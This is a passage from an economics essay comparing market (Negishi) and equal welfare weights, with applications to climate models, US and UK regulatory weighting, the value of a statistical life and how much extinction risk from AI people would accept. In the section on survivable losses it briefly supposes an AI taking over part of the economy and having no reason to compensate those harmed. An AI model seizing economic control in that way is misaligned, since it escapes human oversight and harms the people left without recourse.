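A planner who gives everyone equal weight and can move consumption freely will equalise consumption before doing anything else. An analysis of a safety rule would then become a case for redistributing nearly all wealth. With market weights, no transfer can raise total weighted welfare, so the analysis concerns only the rule.

Market weights also avoid the need for a common scale of utility, because rescaling a person's utility changes their weight by an offsetting amount. In *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018) start from the principle that each person's contribution to social welfare should be proportional to what the final allocation contributes to that person's own welfare. When markets are complete, the weights that satisfy this principle are the market weights.

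Another argument is that taxes can redistribute at least as well as other rules can. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains that a regulation that helps poorer people more than richer people discourages work, just as an income tax does, if people lose some of its benefits as they earn more.

For example, suppose a regulation's benefits shrink by one cent for every extra dollar a person earns, which is like raising their tax rate by one percentage point. Assume the existing tax rate is 30% and taxable income falls by 0.25% when the share of earnings people keep falls by 1%. Income then falls by about 0.36%, and the government loses 11 cents of tax for every dollar the regulation redistributes. An income tax that moved the same money would lose about the same amount. The regulation therefore redistributes no more efficiently than the tax, and it may also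 be wasteful in itself. On this view, governments should choose regulations by adding up their gains and losses in dollars, and use taxes to help the poor.

The last argument concerns compensation. In 1939 and 1940, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a change if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners can usually afford this if gains exceed losses in money. If a government applies the test to thousands of decisions, people who lose from one may gain from another, so most could be better off overall even if nobody pays compensation.

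### How climate models used market weights

Economists have argued about these weights for years in work on climate change. Several of their models divide the world into regions and calculate the emissions cuts that maximise a weighted sum of regional utilities. One widely used model, William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's RICE, applies market weights, which climate economists call Negishi weights.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how these models calculate the weights. The modeller first runs the model with no weights and no trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they then set each region's weight to the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption and run the model again with those weights fixed, so that a dollar counts the same in every region.

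The modellers' reasons were partly practical. Yang and Nordhaus reported that without the weights, capital from the richest region "inundates" the small channels in the model meant for technology transfers. Another group wrote that climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Alan Manne, who helped build a similar model called MERGE, interpreted the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

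Stanton objects that such a model treats welfare in rich regions as more valuable than welfare in poor ones, and that most people who use its results don't know this. She also finds it contradictory that the models give less weight to an extra dollar for richer people when comparing generations, but not when comparing regions. With a $\gamma$ of 2, a dollar for a future generation twice as rich as ours counts for a quarter as much as a dollar today, but a dollar for a region twice as rich as its neighbour counts the same as a dollar for the neighbour.

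Letting the weights change over time causes a further problem. With a $\gamma$ of 2, a region's weight quadruples when its consumption doubles, so the model treats people in fast-growing regions as if they cared more about the future than they do. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, reports that this distorts saving in the model and that the result is inefficient. Negishi's original weights avoid this problem because they stay fixed.

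One defence is that the weights are meant to identify the outcome that competitive markets would produce if everyone paid for the damage from their emissions, not to express an ethical judgement. Lang quotes one modeller's concession that, if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation has "no compelling normative properties". The argument is a good defence of the model as a description, but it gives a government no reason to adopt the recommended carbon price.

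Stanton accepts that the results would be optimal if redistribution between regions were impossible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* comment on her article argues that this concedes too much, because even if nobody can redistribute income, a good policy is still the one that maximises the sum of people's utilities, counted equally. Lang's model applies this idea by giving everyone equal weight and forbidding transfers between regions, which leaves no way to equalise incomes. People who fear that equal weights must lead to massive redistribution are therefore confusing a planner's values with the options the planner has.

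### What equal weights do to the price of carbon

With market weights, the best carbon price equals the total monetary damage across regions from one more tonne of emissions. Every region faces the same price, which minimizes the total cost of cutting emissions. With equal weights, the best price differs between regions, because spending a dollar on cutting emissions lowers a poor person's utility more than a rich person's. If people in the North consume four times as much as people in the South and $\gamma$ is 2, the North's carbon price should be 16 times the South's.

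Lang ran RICE with market weights and with equal weights. When regions had separate prices, cumulative global emissions were 21% lower with equal weights than with market weights, because rich countries' extra cuts outweighed the poorest regions' smaller ones. When Lang required a single world price, equal weights raised that price by about 15% in 2025.

Theory alone does not determine whether equal weights raise or lower the single price. Lang proves that they raise it if and only if poorer nations prefer a higher price than richer nations do. In RICE, poorer nations do, mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damages and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States.

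For extinction risk, too, equal weights make policy stricter only if poorer people would accept less risk than richer people. We therefore can't infer from the climate result whether equal weights would make AI policy stricter or looser.

Economists also apply equity weights to the social cost of carbon, the total damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They multiply each person's loss by the ratio of that person's marginal utility to a reference person's. The choice of reference person can greatly change the figure. Suppose a tonne costs each member of the hundred-person economy one dollar, and marginal utility falls by 1.4% when consumption rises by 1%.

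| Whose dollar is the unit | Social cost of the tonne |
|---|---|
| No equity weights | $100 |
| One of the ninety | $90 |
| A person with average consumption | $238 |
| One of the ten | $2,590 |

The three weighted figures describe the same loss of utility. One of the ten would have to give up $2,590 to lose that much, because losing a dollar reduces their utility so little. A rich country that gives everyone in the world equal weight should therefore use the largest figure when deciding how much of its citizens' money to spend on cutting emissions. The British government used an equity-weighted estimate in the early 2000s. Lang notes that such estimates usually assume emissions are not at their best level, so they are not the same as the best carbon price.

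### Who has the right to impose the risk?

Efficiency is not a reason to prefer market weights, though their defenders often cite it, because other weights also lead to efficient outcomes. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, show that different sets of weights correspond to different property rights. If countries have a right to pollute, those who benefit from cuts must pay for them, whereas if countries have a right to be free of pollution, the polluters must pay. Each rule leads to an efficient outcome with its own weights, and Negishi weights correspond to a mixture of the two.

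When a project risks extinction, the allocation of rights can decide the outcome. Suppose an outside company could earn 100 units of consumption a year, as much as the whole hundred-person economy consumes, from a project with a 2% chance of killing everyone. Everyone in the economy has the utility function $7-1/c$.

If the company has the right to go ahead, the people have to pay it to stop. Each of the ten would give up at most 2.36 units a year, and each of the ninety at most 0.024. Their combined offer of 25.7 units is less than the project earns, so the company goes ahead. If the people have the right to refuse, each of the ten would want at least 17.9 units a year to accept the risk, and each of the ninety at least 0.027. The total of 182 units is more than the project earns, so the company has to give up the project.

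The gap is so wide because people can pay no more than they own, but they can demand any amount. No amount of money would persuade any of the ten to accept a risk above 2.6%, or any of the ninety to accept one above 28.6%. This utility function probably exaggerates how much the rich would demand, but the same problem arises whenever the utility that money can buy is limited. An analyst who adds up willingness to pay has assumed that the company may impose the risk unless someone pays it not to.

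### When AI makes some people richer

The arguments for market weights are strongest for ordinary economic gains. In the earlier example, AI made the ten rich people ten times richer and the other ninety 10% poorer, so the ten gained 495 units and the ninety lost 4.5. AI is better than no AI if we add up the money, but worse if we weight everyone equally.

Less than 1% of the ten's gains would fully compensate the ninety. Even if 11 cents of every dollar were lost in the transfer, the ten would have to give up only about 5 units. If they pay, nobody is worse off and both sets of weights favour AI, but the mere possibility of payment does nothing for the ninety. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Stanton quotes, concluded that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing".

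A government could avoid most of the dispute by making the payment a condition of approval. The choice of weights would then mainly affect how the remaining gains are divided. Leaving the payment to a later tax law is riskier for the ninety, because by then the ten will be much richer and may have more influence over tax policy.

The tax argument also assumes that one government can tax the winners and pay the losers. AI could put people out of work in countries that have no power to tax the companies responsible. Foreign aid shows that transfers between countries are possible, as Stanton points out, but they are small.

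### When people lose but survive

For large losses, using market weights no longer gives the same result as adding up money. Suppose a disaster destroys 36 units of consumption. If only the ten bear the loss, each person's consumption falls from 5.5 to 1.9. If only the ninety bear it, each person's falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The table measures these losses in three ways, with $\gamma = 2$.

| Who bears the loss | Money | Market-weighted utility | Equal-weighted utility |
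|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | 36 | 104 | 3.4 |
| The ninety | 36 | 180 | 720 |

Market weights still reflect how much worse it is to lose 80% of one's consumption than 65%, but not that the ninety were already poor. With equal weights, the loss is about 200 times as bad when it falls on the ninety.

People can be compensated after a survivable disaster only if someone has both the means and a reason to pay. An AI that took over part of the economy, or a small group that controlled it, might have the means but no reason. Setting up insurance or a fund beforehand would be safer. If people could count on that money, an analyst should count only the losses it wouldn't cover. Otherwise, the analyst should count the full losses.

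People who live on wages also cannot expect the next decision to make up for what they lost in this one. The argument that gains and losses even out over repeated decisions works for road projects, because a new road helps one town this year and another town the next. But AI could hurt the same people repeatedly if each advance makes their work less valuable.

### When nobody is left to pay or be paid

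The tax argument assumes that a government can find the efficient amount of safety separately from dealing with the distribution of wealth. As Lang points out for climate policy, willingness to pay for safety varies with income, so the efficient amount can depend on who has the money. The next table shows how much of total consumption the hundred people would give up to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction.

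| Income elasticity of the value of life | Current distribution | Equal consumption |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.1 | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.06% |

Efficient spending on safety is independent of how consumption is distributed only in the middle row. In the top row, equalising consumption would cut that spending by nearly three-quarters, even though nobody's life would be less worth living. Most estimates of the elasticity are closer to the other two rows, where efficient spending depends little on the distribution, so the tax argument is less wrong in practice than it looks in theory.

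Compensation fails more seriously for catastrophe risk, because people killed in a catastrophe can't be paid afterwards. Any payment would have to come before the risk is taken, so people would receive it whether or not the catastrophe happened, and some risks are so high that no payment is enough. The argument that losses will even out over many decisions also fails, because extinction would leave no later decisions to make up for the loss.

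Future people are another problem for market weights. They own nothing today, so their survival affects the total only if living people would pay for it. Equal weights could give future people a large share of the total, but only if we count people whose existence depends on humanity's survival, and philosophers disagree about whether we should.

For extinction, these failures remove most of the practical arguments that support market weights elsewhere, though they do not show that equal weights are right. The remaining argument is that market weights avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. But they do so by counting the life of one of the ten as worth 165 lives among the ninety, and most governments already reject that kind of calculation by using a single value for every life.

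### Weights in official rules

The US government briefly encouraged a method close to equal weighting. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies on how to analyse proposed regulations. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) allowed them to multiply each income group's gains and losses by

$$w=\left(\frac{\text{group's median income}}{\text{US median income}}\right)^{-1.4}.$$

The exponent means that a 1% rise in income reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 1.4%. Relative to a household at the US median income of 75,000 dollars, an extra dollar would count as 4.7 dollars for a household on 25,000, 25 cents for one on 200,000, and less than 3 cents for one on a million.

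These weights apply to money, while market weights apply to utility. Counting every dollar equally corresponds to market weights on utility. Equal weights on utility correspond to giving poorer people's dollars more weight, in line with their higher marginal utility.

The table applies the method to the hundred-person economy, with average income in place of the median.

| Exponent | Dollar for one of the ninety | Dollar for one of the ten | Ratio |
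|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adding up money) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 36 |

Taken literally, the circular's formula would use the median person, who is one of the ninety. The weights would then be 1 and 0.035, but their ratio would still be 29.

Supporters see such weights as correcting a measurement bias. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that the same effect on someone's life is valued at fewer dollars if that person is poor. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, distinguish weights that correct this bias in willingness to pay from weights that express a concern for equality in its own right, and a person could accept the first kind without wanting the second.

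All past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the proposed weights. The method can recommend strange things. If a household with an income of 25,000 dollars might lose property worth the same amount, the government could use the circular's weights to justify spending 116,000 dollars of a median household's money to protect the property, even though both households would be better off if the median household gave the other 50,000 dollars in cash. Similarly, with a ratio of 29, taking a dollar from one of the ten would be worthwhile even if only four cents reached one of the ninety.

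Hemel complains that the circular counted the benefits of redistribution but never mentioned that it discourages work. He thinks agencies could fix this by including an estimate of the lost tax revenue. At 11 cents per dollar, the loss would rarely outweigh a ratio of 29. The loss would matter more when choosing between a regulation and a tax, since the tax might achieve the same result with less waste.

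OMB issued the final version of the circular in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), that told OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) reports that OMB did so in February. The order's main aim was to reduce regulation, so the withdrawal reflects a change of government more than the merits of the weights.

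Britain has moved the other way. In February 2026 the Treasury published a new edition of the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. The new edition more strongly encourages the use of distributional weights where they are relevant, a change welcomed in Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses an exponent of 1.0 to compare present with future consumption, although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If the government also used 1.0 to compare rich and poor people, a dollar for one of the ninety would count 11 times as much as a dollar for one of the ten.

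Official weights of this kind are unreliable for changes as large as those AI might bring. In the example where the ten became ten times richer, the weights of 2.64 and 0.092 give a gain of about 45 and a loss of about 12, so the change passes. But the weight of 0.092 is the value of an extra unit to someone who consumes 5.5. Once that person consumes 55, another unit is worth only a twenty-fifth as much to them. Adding up the actual changes in utility, with the same exponent of 1.4, gives a gain of 7.6 and a loss of 12.8, so the change fails. An agency that applied fixed weights to transformative AI could therefore approve a change that equal weighting would reject.

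### Can anyone compare people's utilities?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, so economists cannot show that an extra dollar matters more to the poor. Equal weights depend on such comparisons between people, and when people's values of $\gamma$ differ, the choice of scale for measuring satisfaction can change the answer.

The usual solution is to assume that everyone has the same utility function. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that economists often do this to simplify their analysis, although real people may differ in what they want for themselves and for society. The assumption seems tolerable for money as a rough average, because no one has good evidence that the rich as a group enjoy an extra dollar more than other people do. But people may disagree deeply about how much worse extinction is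 than their own death, and assuming a common function ignores that disagreement.

Adding up money still involves comparing people's utility. As Stanton observes, the method rules out such comparisons and then treats everyone's dollars as if they were worth the same. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the result as "one dollar one vote". The paper revives a proposal by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth to use the smallest improvement a person can notice as the common unit. One barely noticeable improvement would count the same for everybody, which would be closer to one person, one vote.

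Edgeworth's unit could in principle settle how to compare a rich person's extra meal with a poor person's. How the unit would apply to death is less clear, because that would require counting the noticeable steps between being alive and not existing.

### Majorities, minorities and the median person

Under equal weights, a majority can also impose a risk on people who object to it. If AI doubles everyone's consumption but carries a 10% risk of extinction, the expected utility of each of the ninety rises from 5 to 5.4, while that of each of the ten falls from 6.82 to 6.22. Total expected utility rises, so the risk is worth taking under equal weights, and the ten cannot opt out. They are rich in this example, but a cautious minority could just as well be poor.

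Market weights do not prevent this, because using them would also lead to approval at a 2% risk, although the ten would accept only 1.3%. Any weighted sum allows some people's gains to outweigh other people's objections. Requiring everyone's consent would protect the minority completely, but a single person who refused all risk could then block any technology, including one that made extinction less likely.

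A government could instead use the preferences of the median person. It would ask everyone for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, then take the middle answer. Since each person reports only a probability, this method needs neither a common scale of utility nor a measure of wealth. A few extremely bold or cautious people would barely change the result. Economists have studied a similar idea, voting on a common carbon price.

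When AI doubles everyone's consumption, the median person is one of the ninety and would accept a 16.7% risk, slightly more than the equal-weight threshold of 14.9%. The median and the equal-weight threshold can differ much more. If 51 people would accept a 20% risk and the other 49 only 0.1%, the median is 20%, while the equal-weight threshold would be roughly 10% if everyone's utility with AI were the same. If two of the 51 became as cautious as the 49, the median would drop to 0.1%, but the equal-weight threshold would hardly change.

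The median does not reflect how much people stand to lose, so it protects a minority even less than equal weights do. A government could instead require more than a bare majority. If 95 of the hundred people had to consent to the doubling, at least five of the ten would have to agree, and the accepted risk would fall from 16.7% to 1.3%.

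## Can a market estimate be corrected to count people equally?

The market's relative risk tolerance is an average of individual tolerances, weighted by consumption. An economist who knows this can try to undo the weighting and count each person once. With two groups of people, the correction takes five steps:

1. Estimate the market's $\gamma$ from asset prices.
2. Find each group's share of total consumption.
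3. Estimate $\gamma$ for one group, most likely the rich, because they own most of the assets.
4. Solve for the other group's $\gamma$.
5. Average the two groups' tolerances by headcount and convert the result back into a $\gamma$.

Suppose the first three steps give a market $\gamma$ of 3.02, a consumption share of 55% for the ten rich people in the hundred-person economy, and a $\gamma$ of 2 for each of them. The ten then contribute $0.55/2=0.275$ to the market's tolerance of 0.331. The remaining 0.056 must come from the other ninety people, who have 45% of consumption, so their tolerance is $0.056/0.45=0.125$ and their $\gamma$ is 8. The average tolerance per person is $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.125=0.1625$, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 6.15.

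The answer depends heavily on the third step. Each row of this table describes a population with a market $\gamma$ of 3.02.

| $\gamma$ of each of the ten | $\gamma$ of each of the ninety | Harmonic mean by headcount | Arithmetic mean by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 1.7 | 58 | 13.5 | 53 |

The arithmetic mean, which is more relevant when people cannot pass a risk on to others, varies even more than the harmonic mean.

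The estimates are unstable because the ninety's tolerance is what remains of the market's tolerance after subtracting the ten's much larger contribution. Changing the ten's $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.9 raises the harmonic mean from 6.2 to 7.3, and changing it to 2.1 lowers the harmonic mean to 5.4. Errors in the other steps have similar effects. With the ten's $\gamma$ at 2, a market $\gamma$ of 2.8 gives a harmonic mean of 4.7, while 3.2 gives 8.0. If the market estimate were 26, as in the standard model of US stock returns, the ninety would need a negative tolerance for risk, which is impossible for people who dislike risk.

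Household data are not nearly precise enough for this correction. Published estimates of $\gamma$ for US stockholders range from about 3 to 10. If the ten had a $\gamma$ of 10, the ninety would have a $\gamma$ of 1.6 and the harmonic mean would be 1.8, so the market would look more cautious than the typical person. Without any estimate for the ten, we would know only that the harmonic mean lies between 1.5 and 16.6.

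If economists could measure $\gamma$ reliably in both groups, they could average those estimates directly and would need the market figure only as a check.

### Could booms and slumps help?

A formula from Hara and colleagues suggests a way to learn more from prices. When people have different constant values of $\gamma$, the market's $\gamma$ falls as total consumption $x$ rises, and the speed of the fall depends on how much people differ:

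$$-\frac{d\log\gamma_{\text{market}}}{d\log x}=\gamma_{\text{market}}^2\sum_i\frac{c_i}{x}\left(\frac1{\gamma_i}-\frac1{\gamma_{\text{market}}}\right)^2.$$

If total consumption rises by 1%, the market's $\gamma$ does not change in the table's first population, but falls by 0.05% in the second, 0.32% in the third and 0.74% in the fourth. An economist who could measure this change could tell the four populations apart.

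However, the formula shows only how much people differ, not which group is bolder. If the ten had a $\gamma$ of 6.15 and the ninety had a $\gamma$ of 1.86, the market's $\gamma$ would still be 3.02 and would still fall by 0.32%, but the harmonic mean by headcount would be 2.0 instead of 6.2. Other forces also seem to move the $\gamma$ that economists infer from prices, and economists could easily mistake the effects of those forces for differences between people.

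### What a perfect correction would leave out

An economist who knew that everyone has a $\gamma$ of 2 would still need the value-of-life ratio $v$ and each person's gains from AI to work out how much extinction risk people would accept.

| Permanent rise in consumption | Accepted risk if $v$ is 6 | Accepted risk if $v$ is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Double | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Tenfold | 13.0% | 7.0% |

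The economist would then have to compare the accepted risk with the probability of catastrophe, on which experts disagree. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. Someone who would accept a 7.7% risk might go ahead on the first estimate but refuse on the second.

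### Pay for dangerous jobs

Asset prices cannot reveal $v$, but choices that change a person's chance of dying are more informative.

Suppose two jobs are alike except that each year one pays 1,400 dollars more and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Among 10,000 people who take the riskier job, we would expect one extra death a year, and their extra pay would add up to 14 million dollars. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency stresses in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

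According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons like this one, while European agencies tend to use surveys that ask what people would pay for safety. Economists can also study what people spend on smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets.

*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) defines the value of a statistical life as the rate at which a person would trade wealth for a better chance of survival. If death has a utility of zero and the person is very likely to survive the year, this rate is approximately $u(c)/u'(c)$.

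Wage data share a weakness with stock prices. The people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, just as the boldest investors hold the most stock. The extra pay for these jobs may therefore understate what the typical person would want. It would also do so if workers underestimated the danger.

US agencies use similar values for a statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million after inflation.

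Agencies do not always use these values. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, but leaving them out amounts to valuing those health effects at zero.

Finding $v$ requires converting the value of a whole life into the value of a year, and the result depends on the discount rate. The health department's figure is for a 40-year-old with 40.7 years left to live. The table shows each yearly value divided by average consumption of 56,000 dollars, and the risk a person with a $\gamma$ of 2 would accept to double their consumption.

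| Discount rate | Value of a year of life | $v$ | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $346,000 | 6.2 | 7.5% |
| 3% | $611,000 | 10.9 | 4.4% |
| 7% | $1,030,000 | 18.4 | 2.6% |

Even if everyone agreed on the value of a statistical life, the accepted risk could therefore vary almost threefold.

### One value for every life

Richer people pay more for safety. Across 189 countries, *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates that the average value of a statistical life ranges from $45,000 to $18.3 million. US agencies still use one value for all Americans, whatever their income. According to Adler and colleagues, the public very strongly resists varying the value by wealth. Regulators rejected a higher value even for airline passengers, who are richer and would have paid for the safety rule themselves.

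The agencies do raise the value as the country gets richer. Kearsley assumes it rises in proportion to real earnings, from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. So an American's life counts for more in 2035 because Americans will be richer, although today a rich American's life counts for no more than a poor American's.

Using a single value for every life comes close to weighting everyone's utility equally. In the economy where everyone has the utility function $7-1/c$, a year of life brings 6.82 units of utility to each of the ten rich people and 5 to each of the ninety poor people. With equal weights, one rich life therefore counts as much as 1.36 poor ones, compared with 165 under market weights. Adler and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, adding up utilities always favours the richer of two people who face the same risk. Some welfare functions that give priority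 to worse-off people can remove this difference.

Using a single value of a statistical life for everyone makes lives count equally, but a dollar of cost still counts the same whoever pays it. Suppose the average value in the hundred-person economy is 14 million dollars and individual values are proportional to consumption, at 77 million for each of the ten and 7 million for each of the ninety. A safety rule would remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each person, at a total cost of 10,000 dollars.

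| How people pay | Net gain to each of the ten | Net gain to each of the ninety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 each | $670 | −$30 | $4,000 |
| In proportion to consumption | $220 | $20 | $4,000 |

An agency using the average value would approve the rule in both cases, because it would weigh a benefit of 140 dollars per person against a cost of 100 dollars. But if everyone pays 100 dollars, the ninety are worse off, since each would have paid only 70 dollars for the extra safety. If a dollar matters 11 times as much to one of the ninety as to one of the ten, the rule then lowers total utility. To weight everyone equally, the agency would have to adjust the costs as well as the benefits.

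### How much would it be worth spending on AI safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones, who also wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much society should spend on reducing the risk. He assumes that AI development will go ahead, so he does not consider whether the risk is acceptable.

If a life is worth 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. The amount worth spending also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's model, a representative person faces a dangerous period of ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. If spending is $x$, the risk is

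$$\delta(x)=(1-\varphi)\,\delta_0+\varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share that spending can remove, and $\alpha$ measures how effective spending is. Jones's main case starts with a 1% risk, half of which is removable. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. The person keeps spending until the utility lost from lower consumption equals the benefit of a better chance of survival.

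| Case | Best spending, share of output each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was small or hard to reduce. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of output, or over $310 billion a year for the United States.

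These results are hard to reconcile with a value of 10 million dollars per life. In the main case, spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 88,000 dollars per person, based on the model's average consumption of 56,000 dollars a year. This spending reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars per life, so a self-interested person would not buy that much safety.

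The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the model. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income, so it should value a life at 18 times ten years' consumption. It instead uses 180, the multiple for one year's consumption, which makes a life count for ten times too much.

With matching units, the best spending in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 60 cents' worth of safety before discounting. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Since the model multiplies the risk by the value of life, the 15.8% figure is correct for a 10% risk, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Jones's case for large spending holds at the risks that many experts fear, but not at the 1% used in the main case unless safety measures are more effective than the model assumes.

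Some measures against catastrophe might well pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, or about $1,200 per American. They think these measures would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would make each American at least 0.055 percentage points less likely to die in one. At a low value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, that reduction in risk is worth about $1,960 to each American, so the measures pass. However, the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation is better evidence for preparing for pandemics than for spending on AI safety.

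### From small risks to extinction

EPA's rules typically reduce a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. The measures that Shulman and Thornley propose would reduce it by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, so their calculation stays close to the range of risks that the evidence covers. Removing a 1% or 10% risk is a much larger change, and multiplying that risk by 10 million dollars can give a sum that many people could not pay.

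The next table shows how much of their consumption a person would give up each year for ten years to remove a single risk of death, if a life is worth 180 years of consumption and there is no discounting.

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| 5% | 90% | 47% | 25% |
| 10% | 180% | 64% | 31% |

Simple multiplication works well at 0.1% and is tolerable at 1%, but it fails at 5% and above. Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, especially for someone with a high $\gamma$. So if two people place the same value on small reductions in risk, the one more averse to swings in consumption would pay less to avoid extinction.

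The amounts are still very large. In a model where the alternative to extinction is lasting prosperity, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a $\gamma$ of 1 would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Extinction also differs from an accident at work because everyone dies together. A worker who dies may leave money to a family, which makes the death somewhat less bad from the worker's point of view. Extinction leaves no heirs, so an estimate based on wages understates the loss. The estimate also leaves out any value that people place on humanity's future.

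People often consider one accident that kills many worse than the same number of separate deaths. Yet surveys cited by Adler and colleagues suggest that the public does not want governments to use a higher value of life for catastrophes. These findings may not apply to extinction, because plane crashes and nuclear accidents leave most of society alive.

### What to measure next

Better estimates of $\gamma$ would need data on the very rich. Random surveys reach too few of them, so researchers would do better to recruit them directly. They could ask rich and poor people the same questions about large gambles, repeat the questions to correct for random error, and link the answers to records of each person's wealth and spending.

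Yet measuring the value of life or the size of the gain from AI would probably be more useful than measuring $\gamma$. If $v$ is 6 and AI doubles consumption, lowering $\gamma$ from 3 to 1 raises the accepted risk from 5.9% to 10.4%. With a $\gamma$ of 2, the health department's range for the value of life at a 3% discount rate gives accepted risks from 2.9% to 8.9%. The size of the gain matters even more, as the accepted risks calculated above show.

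Surveys could measure the accepted risk directly by asking what probability of extinction people would accept for a stated gain to themselves and to others. If researchers varied who received the gain, they could also separate people's attitudes to risk from their expectations about AI. People find small probabilities hard to judge, so the survey should include risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, some affecting only the respondent and some affecting everyone. The answers would show whether people value a large shared risk consistently with the small personal risks that official values are based on.

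To decide on spending, researchers most need to know how much a given sum would reduce the risk. With matching units and a 1% risk, spending in Jones's model would become worthwhile if spending a year's output removed about 40% of the total risk, rather than a quarter.
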